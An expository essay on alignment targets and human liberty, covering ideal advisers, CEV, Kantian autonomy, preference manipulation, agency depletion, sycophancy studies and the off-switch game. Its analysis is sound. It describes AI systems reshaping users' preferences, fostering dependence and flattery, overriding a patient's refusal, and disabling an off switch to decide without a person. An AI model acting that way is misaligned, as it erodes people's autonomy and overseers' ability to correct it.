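You can accept Railton's account of what is good for you and still deny that anyone may force it on you, because an ideal adviser only gives advice. A commenter on the online essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argues that only some objections to ideal-adviser theories also apply to CEV, because those theories are usually meant to define the good, while CEV is a way of finding it.

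One objection that may carry over is that there is no clear reason to idealize preferences at all. The online discussion *Against utilitarianism* cites a version of it by the philosopher David Enoch. We care whether a watch is working because there is a correct time for it to show. But if what is good for Ruth depends only on what she wants, there is no independent answer for her better-informed wishes to get right. *On the limits of idealized values* suggests a partial reply, that people already ask themselves what they would think if they understood a situation better or weren't biased. An AI that idealizes Ruth's preferences is following a practice of her own if she asks herself this, but otherwise its designers have imposed the practice on her.

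Rosati (1995) questions whether an ideal adviser would have any authority over the real person. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose a woman upsets her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her ideal adviser needs enough empathy to understand how her friends feel, and might want her to stop. If the woman lacks that empathy, she may have no more reason to listen than someone who hates chocolate has to follow a chocolate lover's advice about dessert. Murphy (1999) compares the question of the adviser's authority with the question of whether an agreement that imaginary people would make can bind real ones.

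Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a thoroughly insensitive one, it would have to appreciate both fully, but appreciating each takes a different kind of person. An adviser that could become either would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, likewise argues that the whole approach is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel says that the limitations the theory removes help shape how we value things. For example, someone who knew what every possible career was like might feel none of the excitement that makes a first job worth having.

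Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is very hard to imagine. He also points out that her objections apply to full information, and that she might accept a theory based on what a person is capable of knowing. But if she is right about the extreme cases, even a perfectly aligned AI can't discover what a fully informed Ruth would want, because no such person could exist.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues for another limit, which is that your informed self can't want you to want something that would be irrational for you to want. So what it can reasonably want for you depends on what information it could reliably convey to you. This limit is close to Yudkowsky's short distance. An AI that idealized people only this far could usually explain its conclusions to them and let them decide.

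### Treating people as autonomous agents

Some researchers would rather not base alignment on preferences of either kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI researchers should stop treating preferences as basic when describing people, learning about their values or deciding what an AI ought to do. It says this would help to address problems such as preference change and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour.

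*Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) proposes an alternative based on Immanuel Kant's philosophy. Kant thought that people can act for moral reasons, not just to satisfy their desires, and that this capacity is the foundation of their rights. Wright wants AI systems to understand people as agents with this capacity, and illustrates the difference with a patient, here called Daniel, who refuses a treatment because he is afraid of the pain. Daniel knows that the treatment would be good for him and that he ought to have it, so he doesn't lack information.

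Wright fears that an AI designed to satisfy preferences would decide that Daniel "really" wants the treatment and then force or manipulate him into having it. If he strongly preferred not to be manipulated, the AI would at best treat him like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian AI would assume that Daniel wants to be happy and needs the treatment for that, but not that he has chosen the treatment. It would respect his decision first and help him with his fear second.

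This may be unfair to preference-based designs like Russell's. If Daniel objects strongly enough to being forced, an AI that satisfies his preferences will leave him alone too. Wright's deeper objection is that such an AI would value Daniel's choice only as a means to his overall good, and so would have no reason to respect it when force served him better. The Kantian AI treats his choice more like a side constraint.

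But Kantian ideas can also lead to coercion. Berlin says that Kant conceded that a law can't take away any of your rational freedom if you would approve of it as a rational being, and that this concession "opened wide" the door to rule by experts. An AI might reason that Daniel wants to get well, that a rational person who wants an end accepts the necessary means, and that Daniel's rational self has therefore agreed to the treatment. Wright blocks this argument by insisting that Daniel hasn't willed it. The Kantian proposal protects his liberty only if the AI respects the decisions he actually makes, including the irrational ones.

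### One patient, several targets

Daniel's case shows how much depends on which preferences the AI follows. Suppose he is an adult, the treatment would cure him, and the hospital's AI can predict him perfectly.

| Target | Question the AI asks | Result for Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What has he told it to do? | No treatment |
| Intentions | What did he mean? | No treatment, unless "no" meant "not today" |
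| Present preferences | What does he want now? | Probably no treatment, though he also wants to get well |
| Idealized preferences | What would he want if he were informed, calm and reasoning well? | Treatment, by force if a calm Daniel would approve of force |
| Ideal adviser | What would his fully informed self want him to want? | The treatment is good for him, but this doesn't settle whether anyone may impose it |
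| CEV | What would humanity's idealized wishes agree on? | It depends on whether they agree on a rule for frightened patients |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him? | Treatment, perhaps by force |
| Kantian autonomy | What has he decided? | No treatment without his agreement, but help with his fear |

An AI with almost any of these targets could start by talking to Daniel and offering him better pain relief. If he then agrees, it doesn't matter much which target its designers chose, because the targets conflict only if he keeps refusing.

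Even his present preferences are hard to interpret. He wants to avoid the pain, he wants to be well, and he may wish he were braver. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences come in layers like these, and that it is unclear which should have authority. If the AI goes by what he says today, it leaves him ill, but if it goes by his wish to be braver, it has already started to follow an idealized version of him.

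Defenders of idealized preferences have a good reply to the charge that an AI following them would force the treatment on Daniel. A calm, informed Daniel might want the treatment but not want to be held down for it. The AI should ask his idealized self about the method as well as the result, just as it should ask whether Fred would want it to burn box A. If the AI leaves Daniel untreated, he will regret it, and if it forces him, he may resent that for years. Yudkowsky calls this kind of contradiction muddle, and on his view it should make the AI less willing to push Daniel towards the treatment.

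The reply works for many patients, but not all. A calm Daniel doesn't feel the fear, so he may think it trivial and tell the AI to go ahead, and perhaps he would be grateful afterwards. An AI perfectly aligned with his idealized preferences would then treat him while he struggled. Rosati's question applies here, because the frightened Daniel may not accept the calm one's right to speak for him. Yudkowsky would have the AI count only the parts of a person that the person would want counted, but the AI would still need to know which Daniel's wishes decide that.

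CEV might not decide Daniel's case directly, because Yudkowsky imagined that humanity's volition would choose a small set of general rules rather than manage every detail of people's lives. Daniel can refuse treatment if people would agree on reflection that no one may treat a competent adult by force, but his refusal might not count for much if nearly all of them would agree on compulsory treatment. Either way, other people's wishes help decide what happens to his body.

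The AI that follows Daniel's instructions and the Kantian AI both let him refuse, but they might act differently if he wanted to give his freedom away. Suppose he is ashamed of his fear and tells the AI to make all his medical decisions from now on and to ignore any later objections. For a single operation, this could be like Andrea giving Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard, as long as Daniel can end the arrangement with reasonable notice. If he can never end it, the AI that follows instructions has been told to disregard every later instruction about his medical care. A Kantian AI would have reason to listen when he objects, because he can still decide for himself. An AI that follows present preferences would have to choose between what he wanted when he gave the order and what he wants when he tries to withdraw it.

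## What if the AI changes the preferences it is meant to follow?

Daniel might change his mind after telling his AI to ignore his later objections. The case is harder if the AI caused the change. An AI can satisfy someone's preferences by changing them to fit the way things already are. Suppose Ruth used to insist on managing her own money, but after ten years with a capable assistant she no longer cares to. The assistant now follows her preferences perfectly by making all her financial decisions, but she has much less say over her own affairs than she once had.

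Defenders of the argument from definition count a loss of freedom as misalignment only if people would object to it. An AI that changes what people object to can pass this test no matter how much liberty they lose.

### Sour grapes and the contented dependant

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour anyway. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to discuss adaptive preferences, which people form when they come to want only what they can have. The fox no longer wants the grapes, but he still can't reach them. Elster thought adaptive preferences were a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. A society could do well on that measure by giving people few options and waiting for them to stop wanting more.

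Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation from deliberately changing one's own desires. Someone who takes up meditation to want less has chosen the change, whereas the fox doesn't notice that his desires have changed.

The contented slave in the literature on negative liberty may have stopped wanting what he could not have, as the fox did with the grapes. A contented dependant, who is glad to rely on an AI for her decisions, is a milder case. Ruth's options remained open, but she lost interest in them while her assistant was looking after her. The assistant now takes her lack of interest as a sign that it is doing well.

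Whether Ruth is less free depends on the conception of liberty. If she can still take back control of her account at any time, she has as much negative liberty as before. She may have less positive liberty, either because she can no longer run her own affairs, as Russell feared, or because she would reject the way her new wishes came about. Her negative liberty is at risk later, once hardly any customers want to manage their own accounts. The bank can then remove the option while disappointing almost no one, and an AI that follows customers' present preferences would have no reason to prevent this.

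Adaptation can also be good for people. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching is better off than one who spends the rest of her life mourning her career. An AI that always refused to help people adapt would serve them badly in old age or illness.

### Which moment's preferences count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what alignment could mean if people's preferences depend on what the AI does. In its opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health because that worked better than nagging her about her diet. Alice would end up truly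 satisfied, but when she gave the first instruction, she might have been horrified by this outcome.

Researchers often model an AI's decisions with a *state* of the world, a set of *actions*, and a *reward function* that scores what happens. The AI looks for the way of acting that earns the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* can then change both the world *s* and the person, with probability

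P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The reward for an event also depends on θ, Alice's preferences, because she may score the same event differently before and after the AI changes them. The AI can't maximise total reward until someone decides which of her scores to count.

For example, suppose Ruth starts out independent but will become dependent if the assistant manages her money for the first year. She would score each of the two years as follows.

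| | Ruth manages her money | The assistant manages it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Ruth's score | 6 | 4 |
| Dependent Ruth's score | 1 | 10 |

The assistant can let Ruth manage her own money for both years or manage it for her. If she scores each year as she lives through it, leaving her alone gets 6 + 6 = 12 and managing gets 4 + 10 = 14, so the assistant takes over. If she scores both years by her preferences on the first day, leaving her alone wins 12 to 8. If she scores both by her preferences on the last day, managing wins 20 to 12, because by then she thinks the assistant should have been in charge all along. The assistant knows all these scores but can't determine from them which total to use.

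Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and find that each can go wrong. The table applies them to Ruth.

| Whose preferences count | Plan for Ruth | How the definition can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hers in each year, as she lives it | Manage | It rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy. |
| Hers at the end | Manage | It ignores all her earlier objections. |
| Hers at the start | Leave alone | It can lock people into old preferences or make them miserable. |
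| Those she would have had without the AI | Leave alone, if she would have stayed independent | The AI can't help people improve on what they would have become. |
| Hers in each year, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Leave alone | The AI may be able to do little or nothing. |
| Hers at this moment, with no thought for the future | Leave alone | The AI misses harm that appears later. |
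| One set that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to pick it. |
| All of them: every possible Ruth must like the plan at least as much as the AI doing nothing | Leave alone | Often only doing nothing qualifies. |

In one of their examples, Bob's AI can show him conspiracy theories. He would score this at −100 at first, but once he believed the theories, he would score each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of his scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. An AI that maximizes only his final verdict will convert him if it plans even one step ahead. Following his initial preferences is safer if Bob doesn't believe the theories at the start. If he does, the AI will keep him believing them, and convert him back if he happens to stop.

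Following a person's initial preferences can also go wrong when the person comes to regret them. Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An AI that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even as he begs to stop.

An AI that looks only one step ahead can still change people. It will keep serving clickbait, which pleases them for a moment but makes them trust their recommendations less afterwards. An AI that looked further ahead would stop serving clickbait, but it would also have reason to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with one irreversible change in a person. If she could be more satisfied on average after the change than she ever could be without it, an AI that maximises her satisfaction as she goes along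 will bring the change about, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Most of the definitions leave Ruth in charge of her money, largely because she wanted to be at the start. Suppose her daughter grows up with an assistant that handles everything, and depends on it by the time anyone asks what she wants. If the AI follows the daughter's initial preferences, it will go on managing her money by 20 to 2. It can't easily fall back on what she would have wanted without AI, because nobody knows what she would have been like in such a different world.

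These failures matter for perfect alignment because Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows everyone's preferences and how they will change. The assistant takes over Ruth's finances even though it understands her. The mathematics also doesn't distinguish bad changes from good ones. Bob's numbers would fit a student who hates her first weeks of physics and then comes to love it, and few people would want to protect her from her teacher. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count, and AI systems might too.

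### The argument that aligned AI depletes agency

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) makes the stronger claim that AI systems aligned with human intentions will *tend* to narrow what people want. It defines agency roughly as having future options that are good for you and that you are able to pursue.

1. An intent-aligned AI does what it expects people to approve of, given what they intend.
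2. What people intend depends partly on what the AI does and recommends.
3. It is easier to satisfy people with simple, predictable wants than to solve the difficult problems they would otherwise bring.
4. People are poor at noticing that they have lost control, because they can feel in control when they aren't, so they won't mark the AI down for it.
5. A capable AI will therefore tend to simplify what people want, and they will lose agency.

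The AI could change people's preferences without deceiving anyone or seeking power. The third step is the doubtful one. Simple wants are easier to satisfy, but changing someone's wants can also be difficult, and the AI will do it only if it is easier than satisfying the wants they already have, or if it is a by-product of something else the AI does.

Mitelut and colleagues support the argument with simulations of a person choosing repeatedly among four options. In the simplest, the options give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so their average reward is the same. The person picks at random. An AI watches 10,000 choices and learns from the results which option looks best. Over ten runs, it favoured the four options 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. The person had no favourite, and the AI's estimates of which option was best for her arose by chance.

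In a later simulation, the value that the person places on each of the four options drifts at random, as friends, fashion or the weather might change it. She still chooses all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends whichever option it thinks she values most and makes that option slightly more attractive to her. The AI's effect is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but over 10,000 steps she ends up choosing a single option almost exclusively. She also collects more reward than she did without the AI. If the AI knows only her original values and never updates them, her choices still narrow, but less.

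The result depends heavily on the set-up. A small push that keeps going in the same direction will eventually outweigh larger pushes that partly cancel out, and nothing in the simulation counteracts it. Real people get bored, and their friends tell them when they have become dull. The simulated person also has no way to value variety, so an AI serving her has no reason to preserve it. The other three options are still available to her. She has lost interest in them, which Mitelut and colleagues count as a loss of agency, but a theorist of negative liberty wouldn't yet call her less free. Still, the simulation shows that a person's satisfaction can rise as the range of things she chooses narrows, even if the AI never lies or makes a mistake.

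Mitelut and colleagues expect critics to say that following people's intentions already implies preserving their agency, which is close to the argument from definition. They answer that agency has to be a separate and primary goal, which restates their conclusion, and that most safety research relies on people to evaluate what AI does. The second point is more useful when combined with their fourth step, because if the AI takes its standard from human judgement, and people can't see that they are losing control, the loss won't count as misalignment. A defender who appeals to idealized preferences can avoid this problem, since a fully informed Ruth would notice that she was losing control.

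They propose that an AI choose the action with the highest total of two scores, one for how well it serves people's intentions and one for its effect on everyone's future options. They allow the penalty for destroying options to be so large that no benefit could outweigh it, which would make it something like a side constraint. As a practical start, they suggest checking an AI's recommendations against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

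### What people approve of in today's systems

Developers have trained current AI systems partly on people's approval, so the systems' behaviour is evidence about how well approval works as an alignment target. But their faults can't show what a perfectly aligned system would do, because none of them is perfectly aligned with anything.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated this risk in the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a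 human's.

Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's own summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

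Some users had Claude write all their romantic messages, choose the emojis and decide how many hours to wait before sending, and they came back after each reply for the next instruction. A few regretted it and told Claude "It wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. Others came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them after Claude agreed that the evidence was conclusive.

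Users mostly asked for this. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude as obliging. An AI perfectly aligned with their instructions would also have obliged.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But users who seemed to have taken on false beliefs still gave a higher share of thumbs up than average.

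A developer could catch the regretted messages by asking people for their ratings a week later. Waiting wouldn't help with the false beliefs, because the person giving the rating has changed along with the thing she is rating, as Bob did. We can't tell from these data how common that is, because people who leave ratings may differ from other users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also found that the share of worrying conversations in this sample rose over the year, but they couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the choice of what to rate was responsible.

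They then tested a preference model, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer and then use to train the assistant. They generated 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, meaning ones that take over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each, and let the preference model choose. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it chose disempowering ones about as often as random selection would. So it did almost nothing to prevent the assistant from disempowering people, but it didn't encourage this either, contrary to what the thumbs ratings might suggest. These figures are rough because the model that graded the answers was unreliable in places.

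Experiments on sycophancy, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy, point the same way. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that a sycophantic AI left participants less willing to repair a conflict with another person. This may be partly because its answers mentioned the other person and their perspective less often. Yet participants trusted it more than a non-sycophantic AI, thought its answers were better, and were more likely to say they would use it again. Developers who relied on users' approval would therefore have had reason to keep the AI sycophantic.

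If alignment automatically produced respect for people's agency, that respect should improve as developers get better at making models follow instructions. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) found no consistent sign of this in *HumanAgencyBench*. They used language models to simulate users' requests and grade assistants' responses on six kinds of behaviour that bear on human agency. Support for agency was low to moderate and varied considerably across developers and behaviours. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, but they did worst at avoiding manipulation of the user's values. A developer can therefore do well on one part of human agency and badly on another, so a single target may not cover them all.

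### The wish not to be manipulated

Defenders can reply that people have preferences about their preferences. Ruth doesn't want an assistant to make her dependent so that she is easier to please. A perfectly aligned AI would respect that preference as it would any other, and leave her wants alone. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly, and suggest that letting people score changes in their own preferences might capture autonomy better.

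This would protect Ruth in the two-year example. Suppose she gives a score of −5 to being made dependent. Managing her money then scores 14 − 5 = 9, which is less than the 12 from leaving her alone. But if dependent Ruth were delighted and scored the second year at 20, managing would score 19 and the assistant would take over. A finite dislike of being changed, like any other weight on freedom, protects her only until the AI can make her happy enough afterwards. She is safe if she wants an absolute bar on such changes and the AI follows the preferences she had before it changed her. The drawback, as in Alice's case, is that if a person came to a better view of her own life, her assistant would still follow her old one.

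Much of what changes people's preferences isn't manipulation. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant whether she should change her mortgage. Without lying or flattering her, it could explain the calculation, tell her what most people do, or simply recommend a deal. A friend would choose one of these without knowing how it might affect her, but a perfect predictor knows that the explanation will make Ruth a little more confident with money and that the recommendation will bring her back to ask again next year. It also knows how saying nothing would affect her. It can't obey an instruction to leave her preferences alone, because all its options affect them, so it needs a standard for which effects are acceptable.

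Sharma and colleagues offer a partial answer. On their account, losing a skill matters if the skill was essential for seeing the world accurately, judging what matters to you, or acting on your values. Someone who has GPS isn't disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. Similarly, Ruth can safely forget how to calculate compound interest, but if she forgets how to tell good financial advice from bad, she can't check whether her assistant still serves her. They also think that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement for theirs risks disempowering them even when it aims to help.

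That standard is sensible, but it isn't just a description of what people want, and some would reject it. Many people would rather have a wise adviser tell them what matters than discover it themselves, and religious traditions have often approved of this. Defenders can build the standard into their definition of alignment, but then Ruth's freedom depends on whether they chose a good standard.

People's wish not to be manipulated therefore protects them against an AI that deliberately sets out to change their preferences. It protects them less against an AI that makes them dependent by being useful, which is how most people would expect to become dependent.

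### Should a personal adviser follow the old self or the new one?

People may find it hard to do without such help. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma in which people either become overwhelmed by complicated decisions or let their AI system's designer control how it presents their choices. The philosophers Benjamin Lang and Matthieu Queloz debate an adviser meant to avoid the second problem by helping each user on her own terms.

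Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, contrasts this kind of adviser with one that has a built-in creed, such as Stoicism or Calvinism. A personalized adviser has to decide which version of its user to serve. It can "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever she currently aspires to be, or "drop anchor" by holding to a fixed point of reference. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem, and it is the same problem as Alice's. He proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user work out her values by argument. The adviser points out where her behaviour doesn't match what she says she values or hopes to become, and she takes part in the deliberation and the decision. Lang thinks this should protect her from having her values hijacked.

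Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects that the two sides of this conversation are badly matched. He draws on the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought liberals should try to prevent the worst abuses of power before pursuing the greatest good. If Ruth says she no longer cares about saving money, her AI adviser can answer that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today is an outlier. The adviser might be wrong, but Ruth will find it hard to argue with because it remembers everything she has told it.

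In his reply, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) accepts this description and sees nothing wrong with it, because overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist. If thirty of your closest friends and relatives remembered you saying the opposite, or if you found the same pattern in years of your own diaries, you would be right to hesitate.

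The comparison with Ruth's diaries works for an adviser that has only listened, but hers took part in the conversations it now cites. On some of those 132 occasions, she may have said she cared about saving because it had just persuaded her to. Her diaries would also be weaker evidence if someone else had suggested the entries. Even an accurate record shows only what she used to value, and when people change their minds for good reasons, the first sign is usually an outlier. The adviser could reduce the problem by telling Ruth which of the earlier occasions had followed its own suggestions, and by treating her disagreement as possible new information about what she values, not just as an error to correct.

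Queloz also worries about companies and governments using such advisers to manipulate people. Lang answers that once a properly personalized adviser was paired with a user, it would take in information only from her, so outsiders could influence it only through the basic assumptions its designers gave it. Those assumptions include a theory of how people's values change, which the adviser needs in order to decide whether Ruth has grown or slipped. Lang admits that it would be hard to verify that an adviser wasn't secretly promoting somebody else's values.

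Queloz and Lang's last disagreement is about politics. Queloz fears that a personal adviser will treat injustice as a private difficulty. If Ruth's wages are too low to live on, the adviser may help her budget or feel calmer, and she may never think of joining a union. He wants such advisers to recognise some civic burdens that no user can personalize away. Lang replies that this depends on the user, since an adviser could deepen the political awareness of someone who already cares about politics. An adviser that pushed civic duties on an unwilling user, Lang adds, would no longer be personalized. This is a fair description of personalization, but it implies that an adviser perfectly aligned with a contented dependant would help her stay contented. Lang does accept Queloz's main priority, that preventing domination should come before helping people become what they aspire to be.

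## Would an AI that knows what people want still let them choose?

An AI adviser that remembers everything Ruth has told it may one day predict her decisions, and then it will have less need to ask her. A host stops asking a regular guest whether he takes sugar, because she asked only to learn the answer. But a surgeon who has operated on the same patient ten times still asks for his consent, even if she is sure he will give it, because the decision is his.

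People therefore let each other choose for two reasons. Ruth's choice may show what she wants, or it may be hers to make by right. An AI that asks only to find out what she wants will ask less as it learns more. If the choice is hers by right, her assistant should ask however well it can predict her answer. While it knows little, an AI acting on either reason will ask, so its asking at that stage doesn't show which reason it acts on.

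### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine whose only goal is what is best for a person should ask her first. The game supports coauthor Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people prefer. In the game, a robot can take an action worth U to the person, but it isn't sure what U is. It has three options.

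- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can announce what it intends to do and wait. The person then allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which also yields 0.

Suppose Ruth's assistant is considering moving her savings to another bank. The move is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and Ruth knows whether it would be good for her. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and doing nothing yields 0. If the assistant asks, Ruth allows the move only when it is good for her, so asking yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Because asking has the best expected result, the assistant asks even though it cares only about the result.

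If Ruth gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, she blocks some good moves and allows some bad ones. Asking then yields 5.4 − 0.4 = 5 and is still the best option. But if the assistant already knows that the move is worth +10, it moves her savings without asking. Acting yields 10, while asking yields only 9 because Ruth will wrongly refuse one time in ten.

The general formula covers all these cases. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The advantage of asking is

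Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over everything the AI thinks possible. The value of asking is E[π(U) × U], and max(E[U], 0) is the value of acting at once or doing nothing, whichever is better. In the three examples Δ is 4, 3 and −1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if a person always chooses what is best for her, asking her is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. They also proved that a robot that is certain of the action's value to her has a reason not to ask unless she makes no mistakes. Even if she makes none, asking her is worth the same as choosing correctly for her, so the robot has no reason to ask.

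In Ruth's case, if p is the probability that the move is good and e is her error rate, asking is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). The assistant therefore prefers asking to acting only while p is below 1 − e, so it stops asking once it is more likely than Ruth to be right about the move. The table shows this for an error rate of 10%.

| Probability that the move is good | Act at once | Ask Ruth | What the assistant does |
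|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | Asks |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | Asks |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | Acts |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Acts |

Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that shouldn't offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler on his way to preschool. But the formula doesn't distinguish toddlers from adults. It compares the AI's confidence with the person's reliability, and a capable enough AI may find that most adults are unreliable when making decisions about their pensions.

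Designers can't easily solve the problem by keeping the AI unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI that is too confident in its judgements is hard to correct, but one that isn't confident enough is ineffective, and that extra doubt hurts its performance more when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide. Ruth's assistant could read her messages to find out what she thinks of the new bank, then make the decision without her.

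Defenders of the argument from definition can reply that an AI might know Ruth's preferences perfectly and still not know everything about the world. She may have heard that the new bank is about to close its only local branch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar reason why an off switch would remain useful even if the robot knew exactly what the person wanted. The assistant therefore has good reason to consult her as long as she knows things it doesn't. But it could just ask whether she has heard anything about the bank, and then make the decision itself.

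### Obeying people who make mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person. The robot doesn't know what she values, so it infers her values from her orders and then decides whether to follow each one. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If she sometimes orders something that isn't best for her, the robot can serve her better by sometimes disobeying.

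The robot becomes less obedient as it learns what a person wants. In the limit, it follows an order only when that order is the best one the person could have given, so the order no longer affects what it does. In the long run, the robot also gains more from disobeying people who make more mistakes. People with poor judgement would therefore lose the most control, although they would also get the most help.

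Milli and colleagues didn't recommend building such robots yet, because a robot's model of what people care about is almost certainly wrong somewhere. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot whose model also included irrelevant things erred towards obedience, and still did better than the one that always obeyed. They suggested that a robot obey its first ten orders while it checks whether they fit its model. If they don't, it should keep obeying.

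A designer might leave the value of choosing out of an AI's picture of what people want. If Ruth tells her assistant to leave a poor investment alone because she wants to manage it herself, an assistant that considers only returns and risk will treat her order as a mistake. One that also knew she liked making such decisions could understand the order. Real systems can have gaps like this, which is a strong reason for them to obey. Perfect alignment assumes that the AI has left nothing out, so that reason for giving people the benefit of the doubt disappears.

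### Adding a value for choosing

A perfectly aligned AI would count the value of choosing too. Let c be what it is worth to Ruth to make the decision herself, as in the rule V(h) + c ≥ V(a). When the assistant knows that the move is worth +10, asking is now worth 9 + c, so it asks if c is greater than 1. More generally, an AI that already knows U asks only if

c > e × |U|,

where |U| is the size of the gain or loss at stake. The right-hand side is the average cost of Ruth's mistakes.

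If c is 2, Ruth keeps the decision about her savings. But she doesn't get to make a decision with 100 at stake, where a 10% error rate would mean an average loss of 10, unless the assistant can explain the options well enough to bring her error rate below 2%. This possibility supports the defenders' case, because an AI that values her choosing has a reason to teach her to choose well, although for some decisions no explanation will be good enough.

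Bartling and colleagues' experiment suggests that c grows in proportion to the stakes. If it does, Ruth keeps every decision on which her error rate is low enough and loses the ones she finds hardest. She may also want her assistant to ask her, just as she wants it to obey an off button. Christiano's argument for corrigibility relies on this kind of preference. That preference adds to c, but she still loses a decision when e × |U| is large enough.

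The difference between information and rights is clearest when Ruth makes no mistakes and the AI predicts her perfectly. A traffic system might correctly predict which way she will drive to work and close every other road. She would take the route she wanted and never notice the closures. The system would lose no information by closing the roads, but she would have less negative liberty because she couldn't have gone another way. The system would leave the roads open for her sake only if she valued having alternatives she was never going to use.

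Someone who thinks the choice is Ruth's by right would object to any comparison between c and the loss from her mistakes. If her choice were a side constraint, the AI would ask her whatever the error rate or the stakes.

### Making people's options the aim

Some researchers have made something like liberty the AI's aim, instead of hoping that it will emerge from people's preferences. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to increase a person's influence over what happens next, without trying to work out what she wants. They call this influence empowerment and measure it by how much you can learn about the future from her present action. If she picks at random between two buttons that open different doors, her influence is one bit, the amount of information in one yes-or-no answer. If both buttons open the same door,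 it is zero.

Myers and colleagues tested their method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook in place of a human. In a cramped kitchen, the cook scored about 91 with their assistant, 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's aims, and 69 with one that acted at random. In another kitchen, their assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although a different pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead because that gave the cook's actions more effect.

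This measure of influence differs from negative liberty because it depends on what people actually do. Someone who always presses the same button has no measured influence through that choice, even if the other button works. If Ruth always lets her assistant manage her money, her measured influence over it will be low whether or not she could take back control.

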